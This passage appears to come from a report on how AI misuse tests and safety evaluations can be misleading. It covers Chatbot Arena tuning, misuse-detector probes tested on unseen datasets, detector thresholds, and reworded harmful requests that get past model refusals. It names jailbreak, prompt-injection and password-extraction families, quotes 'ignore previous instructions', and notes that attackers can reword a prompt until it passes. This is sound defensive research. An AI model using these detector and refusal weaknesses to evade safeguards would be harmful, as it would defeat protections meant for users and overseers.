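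Reweighting fails for kinds of misuse that are absent from the test. Their probability in the test is zero, so calculating their weight would require dividing by zero, and there are no responses to weight. In the original example, every prompt comes from the covered families and gets a weight of 0.7. The formula then gives 0.7%, as if the model refused every uncovered request. If the evaluator rescales the weights to average 1, the estimate returns to 1%, as if the model failed equally often on both groups. The test provides no evidence for either assumption. Even if the evaluator knows the 30% share exactly, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.7%, if the model refuses all the uncovered requests, to 30.7%, if it refuses none.

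Weights also correct only for differences that the evaluator has labelled. An evaluator can't estimate the probability of each prompt, so in practice the weights would apply to categories such as weapons or fraud. This works if the model fails as often on the test's weapons requests as on those that users write. But a model tuned to one group of authors may have learned how those authors phrase a request about weapons. The evaluator could then match the share of every category and still underestimate the true failure rate.

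### Chatbot Arena and its users

Chatbot Arena, the site where users vote between two anonymous models, shows what tuning to a source can do even when new questions arrive every day. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about two million of its contests, involving 243 models. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, or 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for images.

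To see how much luck alone can affect a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error overlap. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 private versions would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in.

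New votes are a fresh sample, so they remove the effect of luck, but they come from the same kind of users, so a developer who tuned to the site's users keeps any advantage gained that way. These users are not typical of everyone who might use a chatbot. Many are software developers, and Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer.

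A company that serves its own model through an API receives every question Arena users send to that model, so it can learn a lot about these users. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Even without training on the questions, a company can benefit by using them to choose its mix of training data or to generate similar questions.

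To measure the possible benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena (0%, 30% or 70%). They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging whether each answer was better than that of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. To check whether the gains carried over, they also gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

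| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26.4 percentage points, the 112% relative gain that Singh and colleagues emphasize, but accuracy on MMLU did not rise. They conclude that the gains are highly specific to the Arena distribution.

LMArena correctly objects that the 112% is not a gain on Chatbot Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions scored by an automated judge instead of human votes. This limits what can be concluded about the leaderboard, but the experiment still shows how much a model can improve on a test when its training data come from the same source. Some of the improvement may have come from questions that were not new to the model, because Arena questions often recur. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3%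 appeared again word for word the next month.

MMLU is a weak check on transfer because a model can get better at writing chat answers without learning more chemistry or law. The flat scores therefore rule out a broad gain in knowledge, but not a gain on chat questions from other people. A second set of open-ended questions, written by people who don't use Arena, would have tested that directly. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the site and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

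### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study the same problem with standard benchmarks. They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about an evaluation's tasks during training. For example, a developer who expects multiple-choice questions about science might add many such questions to the training data, but none from the test itself. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues distinguish this from contamination and say it is not malpractice.

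Tuning models to the kind of task in a test can distort comparisons, because developers do it to different degrees. A model family that looks better than another may only have been trained more on that kind of task. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems propose giving every model the same additional training on the task before testing it. Before this adjustment, newer models seemed to be more accurate on MMLU than older ones for the same amount of computing. After it, the researchers report, old and new models followed the same relationship between computing and accuracy.

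A follow-up study, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), used reinforcement learning to familiarise models with the task. On ordinary tests, models fine-tuned for reasoning beat their base models by 27% on average. Most of this advantage disappeared once the base models had also adapted to the task. Some models kept a consistent lead, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's answers. Tuning therefore produced mostly familiarity in some models and a more lasting improvement in others, and the two could not be told apart from ordinary test scores.

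Equal practice helps compare training methods, but it doesn't estimate a product's violation rate, because customers will use the model as the developer released it, without the extra training. In misuse tests, equal practice could show whether one company's lower violation rate comes from better safety training or from more practice with a particular style of harmful request. The company's rate on other styles would still be unknown.

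### Two safety studies that split one pool

Researchers who develop safeguards often build them on one part of a pool of prompts and test them on the rest. Dhar and colleagues review long-standing concerns, including that random splits can give optimistic estimates and represent real use poorly. Two safety papers from autumn 2026 use such splits, and both include some evidence about results outside the pool.

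*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) presents a patch for models that became less safe after fine-tuning. The patch is a small change to the weights, computed from the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Han and Takahashi used about 60% of the prompts from each of 15 public benchmarks to build the patch and kept the other 40% for testing. On eight variants of a small Llama model, the patch lowered the average violation rate on the safety benchmarks from about 49% to 41%.

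Han and Takahashi say that this result measures "within-suite generalization, not out-of-suite robustness". Their harmless prompts originally came from some of the same benchmarks as the test prompts. For two models on which the patch had done badly, they made a new patch using harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. One model's acceptance of harmless requests had fallen by 4.8 points with the original patch but rose by 1.2 with the new one. For the other model, a 4.2-point fall became a 4.5-point rise, but the gain in safety shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6.

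In this experiment, using prompts from the same source as the test worsened the scores for harmless requests. Han and Takahashi had expected this because the design subtracts the average for harmless prompts, which steers the model away from behaviour associated with them. So sharing a source with the test doesn't always make a system look better. But if changing the source used to build a safeguard can turn a loss into a gain, a result from one source is a poor guide to results from others.

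Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, tried to improve the safety instruction in the system prompt of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They used a language model to expand an existing benchmark from 100 to 300 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and divided these into training, validation and test sets of 100 pairs each. They gave the three sets the same mix of subjects and difficulty to prevent a shift in distribution between them. The test set is therefore a good check for overfitting to individual prompts, but it can't reveal a distribution gap.

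One method adjusted the instruction's numerical representation inside the model rather than its wording. It produced 11 versions that lowered both the violation rate and the over-refusal rate (the share of harmless requests that the model refuses) on the validation set. Dherin and colleagues tested these versions on the held-out pairs and then on two outside benchmarks. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, while XSTest also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

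| Prompts | Rates with the original instruction | Results for the 11 new versions |
|---|---|---|
| Test set from the same pool | 13.8% violations, 19.6% over-refusal | 10 improved on both rates |
| AdvBench | 16.0% violations | All 11 had fewer violations (median 11.9%), one significantly |
| XSTest | 1.1% violations, 44.1% over-refusal | 10 had fewer violations; all 11 had more over-refusal (median 52.9%) |

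The improvement on harmful requests carried over to AdvBench, but the improvement on harmless requests became a clear decline on XSTest, where no version did better on both measures.

A second method kept the original instruction and added a string of ordinary tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Like the first method, it produced 11 promising versions, 10 of which improved both rates on the test set. On XSTest, which is outside the pool, over-refusal fell for seven of the 11 versions and violations fell for only five, whereas the first group tended to show the opposite pattern.

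The test set still helped detect ordinary overfitting. When Dherin and colleagues applied the first method to a much longer instruction, they found eight versions to test. Six of these raised over-refusal on the held-out pairs by 17 to 45 points, an increase that a developer relying on the validation set alone would have missed.

### When tuning carries over

Tuning can teach a model a general rule. For example, a model trained to refuse direct questions about weapons may get better at recognising harmful intent, and then also refuse requests in forms it wasn't trained on. In the worked example, only about 11% of the improvement carried over, because violations fell by 19 points in the covered families and by two in the others. If they had fallen by 17 points in the other families, to 3%, the true rate in use would have been 1.6%, and the test score of 1% would have been a fairly good estimate.

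The evidence on how much of the gains carry over is mixed. In the study by Dherin and colleagues, the first method's versions lowered violations on AdvBench by a median of 4.1 points, as large a reduction as the 3.9 points that the strongest version achieved on the test set from its own pool. However, most of the individual changes on AdvBench could be due to chance. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for decisions such as sorting bank customers' questions, found that much less carried over. A model with 0.6 billion parameters improved from 22.2% to 60.5% on that sorting task, but gains at both model sizes stayed largely within the kinds of task that the training data covered. Neither study tested the large commercial models whose violation rates matter most.

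Even when a test understates every violation rate, it may still put models in the right order. For two models A and B,

R_use(A) − R_use(B) = [R_test(A) − R_test(B)] + [gap(A) − gap(B)]

If both models have the same gap, the second bracket is zero and the test gives the correct difference. This is roughly what happened with ImageNet, where accuracy fell on the new images but the ranking hardly changed. The test can rank models in the wrong order if one developer has tuned to it much more than another. Let A be the tuned model from the example, with violation rates of 1% in the covered families and 18% in the others, and let B be a model that nobody tuned to this test, with rates of 4% and 8%. A scores 1% on the test and B scores 4%, but their true rates in use are 6.1% and 5.2%, so B is safer.

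Comparing a model with its own earlier version has the same weakness. In the example, the test score falls by 95%, from 20% to 1%, while the true rate falls by about 70%. The developer would be right that the new version is safer but would overstate the improvement. If tuning had made the model worse on requests the test distribution doesn't cover, the test score could fall even though the true rate had risen.

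### Evidence that would separate the cases

A developer can find out how much of an improvement carries over by testing on prompts from a source that nobody used for tuning, such as new authors or a kind of attack that the developer deliberately left out. The tuned model's score on this new source isn't enough. Its prompts may simply be harder, as Recht's group concluded about the new ImageNet images. The developer therefore needs to test the model from before tuning on both sets as well:

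| Before tuning (old source / new source) | After tuning (old source / new source) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | 1% / 18% | Tuning taught the model mainly about the old source |
| 20% / 20% | 1% / 2% | Tuning taught the model something more general |
| 20% / 40% | 5% / 10% | The new prompts are harder, and tuning helped equally with both |

In the third row, violations fell by three quarters on both the old and new sources after tuning. The tuned model fails twice as often on the new source as on the old one, but so did the earlier model, so the difference is not evidence of poor transfer.

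Such a test can be small. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example adds 200 independent prompts from the uncovered families to the original 10,000. The violation rate on the 200 new prompts would be about 18%, with a margin of 5.3 points. If the evaluator also knows that the uncovered families make up 30% of misuse, the combined estimate is 6.1%, with a margin of about 1.6 points. Those 200 prompts improve the estimate far more than another million from the covered families would.

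The 30% usually comes from records of how people have used earlier systems. Those records don't help with kinds of misuse that nobody has noticed yet, and evaluators can't write test prompts for those kinds either. The new source also stops being useful as a check once developers tune to it. If they read the 200 failures and train the next version on similar requests, those families become covered too, and evaluators need prompts from yet another source to measure how far the new improvement carries over.

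## Misuse detectors tested on sources they were not trained on

Training a misuse detector takes less compute than training a language model, so researchers can leave out one source of prompts, train on the rest and test on the missing source. Most published tests instead train on several datasets combined and test on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A detector can then do well on prompts it hasn't seen by learning what each dataset looks like.

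### Leave-one-dataset-out step by step

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious ones include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The harmless ones include general instructions and emails from the energy company Enron. Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a similar one, which left 17 sources, and then

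1. set one source aside;
2. trained a detector on the other 16;
3. recorded that detector's score for every prompt in the source set aside;
4. repeated this until each source had been set aside once;
5. calculated results for each source and for all the recorded scores together.

This is k-fold cross-validation with whole datasets as the folds. Researchers in other areas of machine learning had already used the idea, and Fomin applied it to detecting malicious prompts.

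The detectors were linear probes. Each probe takes the numbers that make up a language model's internal state at the end of a prompt (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B), multiplies each by a learned weight, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Fomin measured performance mainly by AUC, the chance that a harmful prompt outscores a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

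| Language model that the probe reads | AUC in 5-fold cross-validation | AUC on unseen sources | Gap that Fomin reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

The two AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about four pairs out of 1,000 in cross-validation, and in 88 out of 1,000 on unseen sources. A conventional holdout test did not reveal this drop in performance, as the AUC was 0.997 on the test sets that come with six of the datasets.

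Fomin used accuracy on the unseen sources to choose which layer of the Gemma and Qwen models to read, so those sources partly served as a validation set. The figures for unseen sources are therefore probably a little too high for these models.

Fomin's pooled AUC compares scores from different probes, because 11 of the 17 sources contain only malicious or only harmless prompts and so have no AUC of their own. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even when each ranks its own prompts well. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the AUC within the six mixed sources also varied widely, from 0.655 to 0.994.

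The results for single datasets are easier to interpret. This table shows the share of prompts that the Llama-3.1-8B probe classified correctly:

| Dataset | Test set from a known source | Whole source unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
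| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (injections and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little. For Enron, the false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A company that installed such a detector on its email system after seeing the first figure would find it flagging about one in six ordinary messages.

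Accuracy on one unseen source was a poor predictor of accuracy on another, even when the two had similar content. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the probe caught 90.8% of the first and 42.8% of the second. The detection rate also depended on the language model. For InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections aimed at agents, it was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and zero with Qwen-3.5-2B.

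### Recognising the source instead of the harm

Fomin's proposed explanation is that a probe can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. If every Enron email in the training data is harmless and every Mosscap prompt is malicious, the source is enough to label the prompt correctly. This raises cross-validation scores because every source appears in both the training and test folds. It doesn't help with a source the probe has never seen, and can even cause errors. When Fomin held out Enron, most of the remaining emails came from two datasets of email attacks, so the probe may have learned to associate emails with attacks.

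The information needed for this shortcut is available to the probe. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from. Using the same internal state as the probe, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. It reached 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the internal state down into a much larger set of features, each ideally standing for one concept.

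To find out whether a detector relied on such information, Fomin trained one on the autoencoder's features and compared each feature's weight with and without each dataset. Let w be a feature's weight in the detector trained on everything, and w₋ᵢ its weight when dataset i is missing. The feature's retention is the lowest ratio over all datasets:

r = minᵢ (w₋ᵢ / w)

A feature whose weight falls from 2 to 0.5 when one dataset is left out has a retention of 0.25. Fomin classed a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, and found that 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts. Eight of them hardly separated malicious prompts from harmless ones. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts and so looked like real signs of an attack, but one kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. A cutoff of 0.3 would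 give 7 shortcuts instead of 14, and a cutoff of 0.7 would give 28.

If these 14 features caused the gap, removing them should improve the detector's performance on unseen sources. Fomin removed all 14, and the average AUC on the mixed sources went from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features may carry the same information about the source, so that removing 14 out of more than 100,000 changes little, or the gap may have another cause. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

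Fomin removed the 16 directions in the model's internal state that best identified the dataset, then trained the probe. Accuracy on unseen sources fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02 points on average. The directions that identify a source therefore seem to also carry some information about harm. The effect varied greatly between datasets, with detection rising by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

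Leaving out a dataset can also change the types of attack and the amount of data in the training set. Mosscap and the small dataset merged into it are the only collections of password extraction attempts, so a probe trained without them is tested on a kind of attack that is missing from its training data. BIPIA, a set of prompt injections, supplies about 29% of the malicious prompts, so leaving it out makes the training set much smaller. Some of the gap might therefore remain even if a probe could not distinguish the datasets.

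### Seven fixes that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their sources:

| Method | Change in accuracy on unseen sources |
|---|---|
| Train the detector so that a second classifier can't identify the source | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions that identify the source | −1.75 points |
| Give prompts from large datasets less weight | −1.0 points |
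| Do the same, but less strongly | −0.5 points |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 points |
| Balance harmful and harmless prompts | 0 to −0.1 points |
| Remove 22 shortcut features (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 points |

These changes are measured in accuracy, so they can't be subtracted from the 8.4-point gap in AUC. But they are far smaller than the losses of 17 to 25 points on four of the six datasets with their own test sets. The first method helped on average, but its results varied between training runs. Fomin tried a limited range of settings for each method and does not rule out better ones.

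A developer who keeps trying fixes and picks the one that does best on unseen sources is tuning to those sources. The developer needs to reserve one or two other sources for a final test and not use them to choose a fix.

### The same detectors on two splits of one collection

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, compared detectors on two splits of the same collection. They gathered 43,523 prompts from nine sources. For the first split they shuffled everything and put 15% in the test set. For the second they trained on four sources and tested on the other five, then trained each type of detector again from scratch, with one possible exception. The table gives recall, the share of malicious prompts that a detector flagged:

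| Detector | Random split | Split by source |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (word frequencies) | 95.5% | 27.0% |
| LightGBM (decision trees on word and character frequencies) | 95.9% | 26.0% |
| Random forest | 94.1% | 6.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3 (small language model) | 95.5% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B (larger language model) | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Mamba-130M (small language model of another design) | 95.6% | 97.5% |

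A shortage of training data can't explain these drops, because the split by source had slightly more training prompts than the random one. The language models had smaller drops than the detectors based on word frequencies, which give almost no weight to words missing from their training data.

The detectors that use less compute also made mistakes with high confidence. Majhi and colleagues built a pipeline that passed a prompt from LightGBM to Mamba only when LightGBM's confidence was low. LightGBM and a simple keyword filter missed 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks. Mamba caught only 397 of these, mainly because LightGBM had labelled most of the rest harmless with high confidence. The pipeline worked well on the random split, so a developer who relies on a detector's uncertainty to catch unfamiliar attacks could easily overlook this problem.

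However, the split by source also changed the type of prompt. The four training sources are mostly jailbreaks, with phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The five test sources include AdvBench and HarmBench, whose prompts ask directly for something harmful. The low recall therefore reflects both unfamiliar authors and a different task.

The test set is lopsided too, with 3,196 malicious prompts and only 100 harmless ones. Majhi and colleagues mainly report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are malicious:

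F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Mamba had an F1 of 0.981 on this test set and flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts. A detector that flagged every prompt would have had a higher F1 of 0.985, with a precision of 97% and a recall of 100%.

Mamba's high recall may not show that it can handle new sources, because Majhi and colleagues seem to have used one trained version of Mamba for all their tests, and its training data may have included prompts from the five test sources. In a further experiment, they trained DeBERTa and Gemma on the random split, which did include those sources, and tested them on the same five. DeBERTa's F1 rose from 0.645 to 0.969, and Gemma's from 0.795 to 0.997. The random split puts 70% of every source into training, so the detectors had probably been trained on most of the test prompts. The higher scores show that these prompts are not too hard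 to classify, but they don't measure performance on prompts the detectors haven't seen.

### Thresholds and repeated requests

A detector needs a threshold to block anything, and the source of the prompts matters when setting it, too. A developer typically runs the detector on some harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that it flags a chosen share of them, such as 5%. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the detector then flags the same share of other harmless prompts. They studied four types of detector that read a model's internal state and one that looks for improbable text, each on four language models.

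Tehabsim and colleagues first set the detectors' thresholds using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On prompts from real chatbot users, a detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the language model, and a linear probe flagged between 12.4% and 19.8%. Chance could account for rates up to about 9% when thresholds are set on only 200 prompts. When they set the thresholds on prompts from real users instead, the false alarm rates came close to 5%, but the detectors caught fewer attacks. The linear probe's average detection rate over 12 families of jailbreaks fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2, and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna.

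A detector with a high AUC could still miss most attacks. In the SAA family, the attacker adds a fixed template and a string of odd characters to a harmful request. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 for this family but caught only 11.4% of the attacks. If every attack got the same score, and that score was higher than the scores of 94% of harmless prompts, the AUC would be 0.94. But a threshold that flagged only 5% of harmless prompts would be above that score, so the detector would miss every attack. It would catch them all if the developer accepted false alarms on 7% of harmless prompts. MTK came close to this extreme, since its detection rate rose from 11.4% to 100% when its false alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

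Fomin's AUC of 0.912 on unseen sources therefore can't be converted into a detection rate. A developer would also have trouble choosing a threshold for Fomin's probe on a new source, because the best threshold for balancing missed attacks against false alarms ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the mixed sources.

The hundreds of SAA prompts in the published set that Tehabsim and colleagues used all contain the same harmful request with different strings added, so a poor result could have been specific to that request. To check, the researchers put 850 different requests into the same kind of attack. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, so the weakness was not limited to one request. Without the added strings, it caught 93.5% of the same requests on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, which suggests that the strings caused the misses on those two models. On Vicuna,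 it still caught only 6.7%.

### Harder prompts and mismatched tasks

Two other studies report large drops, but their tests changed several things at once. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public misuse detectors on prompts from published datasets and on 145 new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, got 91.0% of the public prompts right but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that its developers may have trained it on the public prompts, but notes that the results can't prove this.

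Of the 145 new prompts, 135 (93%) call for refusal, compared with about 60% of the public ones. That difference alone can lower the accuracy of a detector that seldom flags anything. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught a similar share of the harmful prompts in both sets, about 21% or 22% of the public ones and between 19% and 27% of the new ones. These figures are ranges because Young gives no separate results for the ten harmless new prompts. The 26-point drop came almost entirely from the shortage of harmless prompts in the new set. Qwen3Guard did become less accurate on harmful prompts. By the same calculation, it caught about 90% of the public ones and only 29% to 36% of the new ones.

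Young also wrote the new prompts to be harder, hiding harmful aims behind plausible business, research or security work. In one, a supposed supplier asks how to get access to a company's vendor database. A detector trained to flag requests for dangerous content could reasonably let that through. Young acknowledges that the new set may be biased towards attacks expected to succeed, and gives it a margin of error of 8.2 points.

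The public and new prompts therefore differ in difficulty as well as in whether developers could have seen them. To separate these two effects, Young would have needed a version of Qwen3Guard from before any training on the public prompts, or new prompts written in the same style as the public ones. Another detector, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, lost only 6.5 points, but this isn't good evidence that the new prompts were no harder, because it was right on only 56.2% of the public prompts and got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong.

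Young gives a total of 1,445 prompts, but the numbers listed for the five sources add up to 1,545. The mistake is probably in the list rather than the results, because the published accuracy figures fit 510 harmless prompts, not the 610 listed.

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report the most extreme drop. A detector from the company ProtectAI had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts written by a language model and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. The researchers treat this as evidence of memorisation, because the 50 prompts overlapped with public data that the detector might have been trained on.

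A mismatch between detector and test is at least as likely an explanation. ProtectAI built the detector to find prompt injections, but half of the JailbreakBench prompts are harmless and the other half are plain harmful requests, such as asking for a phishing email, which involve no injection. In Fomin's tests, the same company's detector caught 100% of password extraction attempts and 73.6% of jailbreaks, but none of the plain harmful requests. If it had only memorised old attacks, it should have caught some of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, which are also old and public. Majhi and colleagues found the reverse with a small version of Llama Guard, which is built to detect harmful content. It had an F1 of zero on their jailbreaks, which they attribute to its categories not covering such attacks.

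Neves and colleagues' own detector, GuardNet, fell from an F1 of 0.92 to 0.71 on the same two tests. Both scores are too optimistic because they use whichever threshold worked best on the test prompts. The 0.71 is also only slightly above the 0.67 that a detector would get by flagging all 200 JailbreakBench prompts. GuardNet wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless prompts in that set.

### Choosing what to hold out

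To avoid such mismatches, a developer can first decide what should be new to the detector and what should stay the same. Each choice of held-out group answers a different question:

| What the developer holds out | Question that the test answers |
|---|---|
| Every version of certain requests | Can the detector handle new requests from sources it knows? |
| A source | Can it handle prompts that other people wrote or formatted? |
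| A harm category, such as drugs | Can it recognise harm in a subject missing from its training data? |
| An attack family, such as role-play | Can it recognise a technique it has not seen? |
| All prompts after a certain date | How well would last month's detector have handled this month's prompts? |

Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) made two of these choices in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, where they trained classifiers to judge whether a chatbot's response was harmful. They put each question to 16 chatbots, often with several attack techniques, and used grouped folds to keep all the responses to a question together. For a final test, they held out two complete benchmarks, JailbreakBench and the public prompts from AILuminate.

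Jeon and colleagues point out that the responses in the final test also came from different chatbots than those in the training data and were labeled differently. The test is therefore a broad check, but if accuracy falls, it can't show which change was responsible. The labels are a particular concern because they describe the prompts, not the responses. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, a classifier that correctly calls the refusal harmless may be marked wrong. The test set's 42,899 responses also come from only 1,400 prompts, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of responses.

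A developer can separate the effect of new authors from the effect of a new technique by changing one at a time. To measure the effect of new authors, the developer could test on role-play jailbreaks from a new source if the training data already include role-play from other sources. To measure the effect of a new technique, the people who wrote the training prompts could write a kind of attack that is absent from the training data.

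Fomin left out entire categories as well as single datasets, and the results show that the choice can matter a lot. The probe classified 71.1% of plain harmful requests correctly when either AdvBench or HarmBench was left out of training, but only 44.6% when both were. Part of its success on one had depended on training with the other. For jailbreaks and for prompt injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one point more than leaving out a single dataset. Detection of one set of email attacks improved by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were also left out.

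Sources can also overlap. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them harmless, had an exact copy in another dataset, so a held-out dataset sometimes contained prompts that were also in the training data. Developers therefore need to check for copies across the split even when they hold out whole datasets.

A developer who splits data by date must also decide what to do with copies, because a jailbreak shared in June will often turn up again in July. Those repeats are part of July's traffic, so the developer should keep them in the test set when estimating how many of July's attacks a detector would have caught, but remove them when measuring detection of new attacks. In both cases, the developer must also set the threshold using prompts from before the cutoff date, since July's prompts were not available in June.

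The number of groups limits the precision of the estimate, however the groups are defined. Fomin's 95% interval for the Llama-3.1-8B probe's AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, is narrow because it is based on 105,034 prompts. It does not account for how the result might differ with another set of sources. Six of the sources contain only malicious prompts, and the probe's detection rates on them were 90.8%, 42.8%, 98.9%, 71.4%, 79.4% and 55.8%. The average is 73%, with a standard deviation of 21 points. If these six were a random sample of all possible sources, the 95% margin for the average would be about 22 points, and a rough 95% range for the next single source would run from about 14% to 100%. More prompts from the same six sources would hardly narrow that range.

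Fixing a detector with examples from one held-out group can also make it worse at detecting others. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of reference prompts, and Tehabsim and colleagues replaced an eighth of that bank with examples in the style of the SAA attacks. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA got worse and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. After such a change, SAA is no longer an unseen family, and the developer has to retest the others to measure any loss in detection.

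None of these splits measures resistance to a determined attacker, because nobody wrote the prompts to evade the detector under test. Fomin warns that a detector with a small gap between known and unseen sources may still fail against attacks designed to evade it, and Tehabsim and colleagues tested only published jailbreaks. Even if a detector catches 98% of prompts in every held-out source, someone who can see that a prompt was blocked can keep rewording it until one version gets through.

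## Refusals tested on reworded and unpublished prompts

Misuse detectors can learn to recognise the datasets they trained on, and a language model's refusals may similarly depend on familiar wording. An evaluator can test this by sending the finished model the same harmful requests in different words, since retraining a large model without one source of prompts is too expensive. If the model refuses one wording and complies with another, its score on the first is a poor guide to how it will respond to other people who want the same thing.

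### How a rewording test works

The evaluator writes a new version of each harmful request in a set, keeping the same aim, and compares the model's violation rates on the original and new versions. Because each request is paired with its own new version, differences in subject matter between requests cancel out.

Suppose a model complies with 8 of 200 original requests and 40 of their reworded versions. It complies with both versions of 5 requests, only the original version of 3, and only the reworded version of 35. The violation rate is higher on the reworded requests by (35 − 3)/200, or 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.6 points.

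That calculation assumes only the wording changed. A new version may also be vaguer than the original, or so harmless that the model should answer it. So the evaluator needs evidence that the harmful intent is still there, which is the hardest part of the test to get right.

Evaluators can also compare published prompts with unpublished ones of the same kind, to see whether a model treats the published ones differently.

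### Natural questions related to published ones

Google DeepMind published an early test of this kind in December 2024, when GPT-4o was one of the leading models. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) started from the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. It used language models to generate about 1,000 plain paraphrases of each request and about 1,000 natural questions related to it, without telling those models to look for ways around refusals.

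GPT-4o refused all 100 originals. For 89 of them, however, at least one of the 1,000 related questions got a harmful answer. The 0% and the 89% are not comparable, because one counts single attempts and the other counts successes in 1,000 attempts. A model that failed independently on only 0.3% of wordings would fail at least once in 1,000 attempts on 95% of requests. Average violation rates, calculated here from the mean number of successful prompts per request, are a fairer comparison:

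| Model | Original requests | Plain paraphrases | Related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 26.4% | 12.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 11% | 18.2% | 7.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 35.7% | 9.5% |

Finding no violations in 100 requests is evidence only that the true violation rate is below about 3%, so GPT-4o's increase from 0% to 2.2% on plain paraphrases could be due to chance.

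The related questions are more informative. The three older models at the bottom of the table failed on them less often than on the originals, which suggests that the related questions were not harder to refuse, but the three newer models failed on them more often. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the newer models' training data included the JailbreakBench requests, which would explain this pattern. The pattern doesn't prove this, because the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways, and a model that never failed on the originals could not do better on the related questions.

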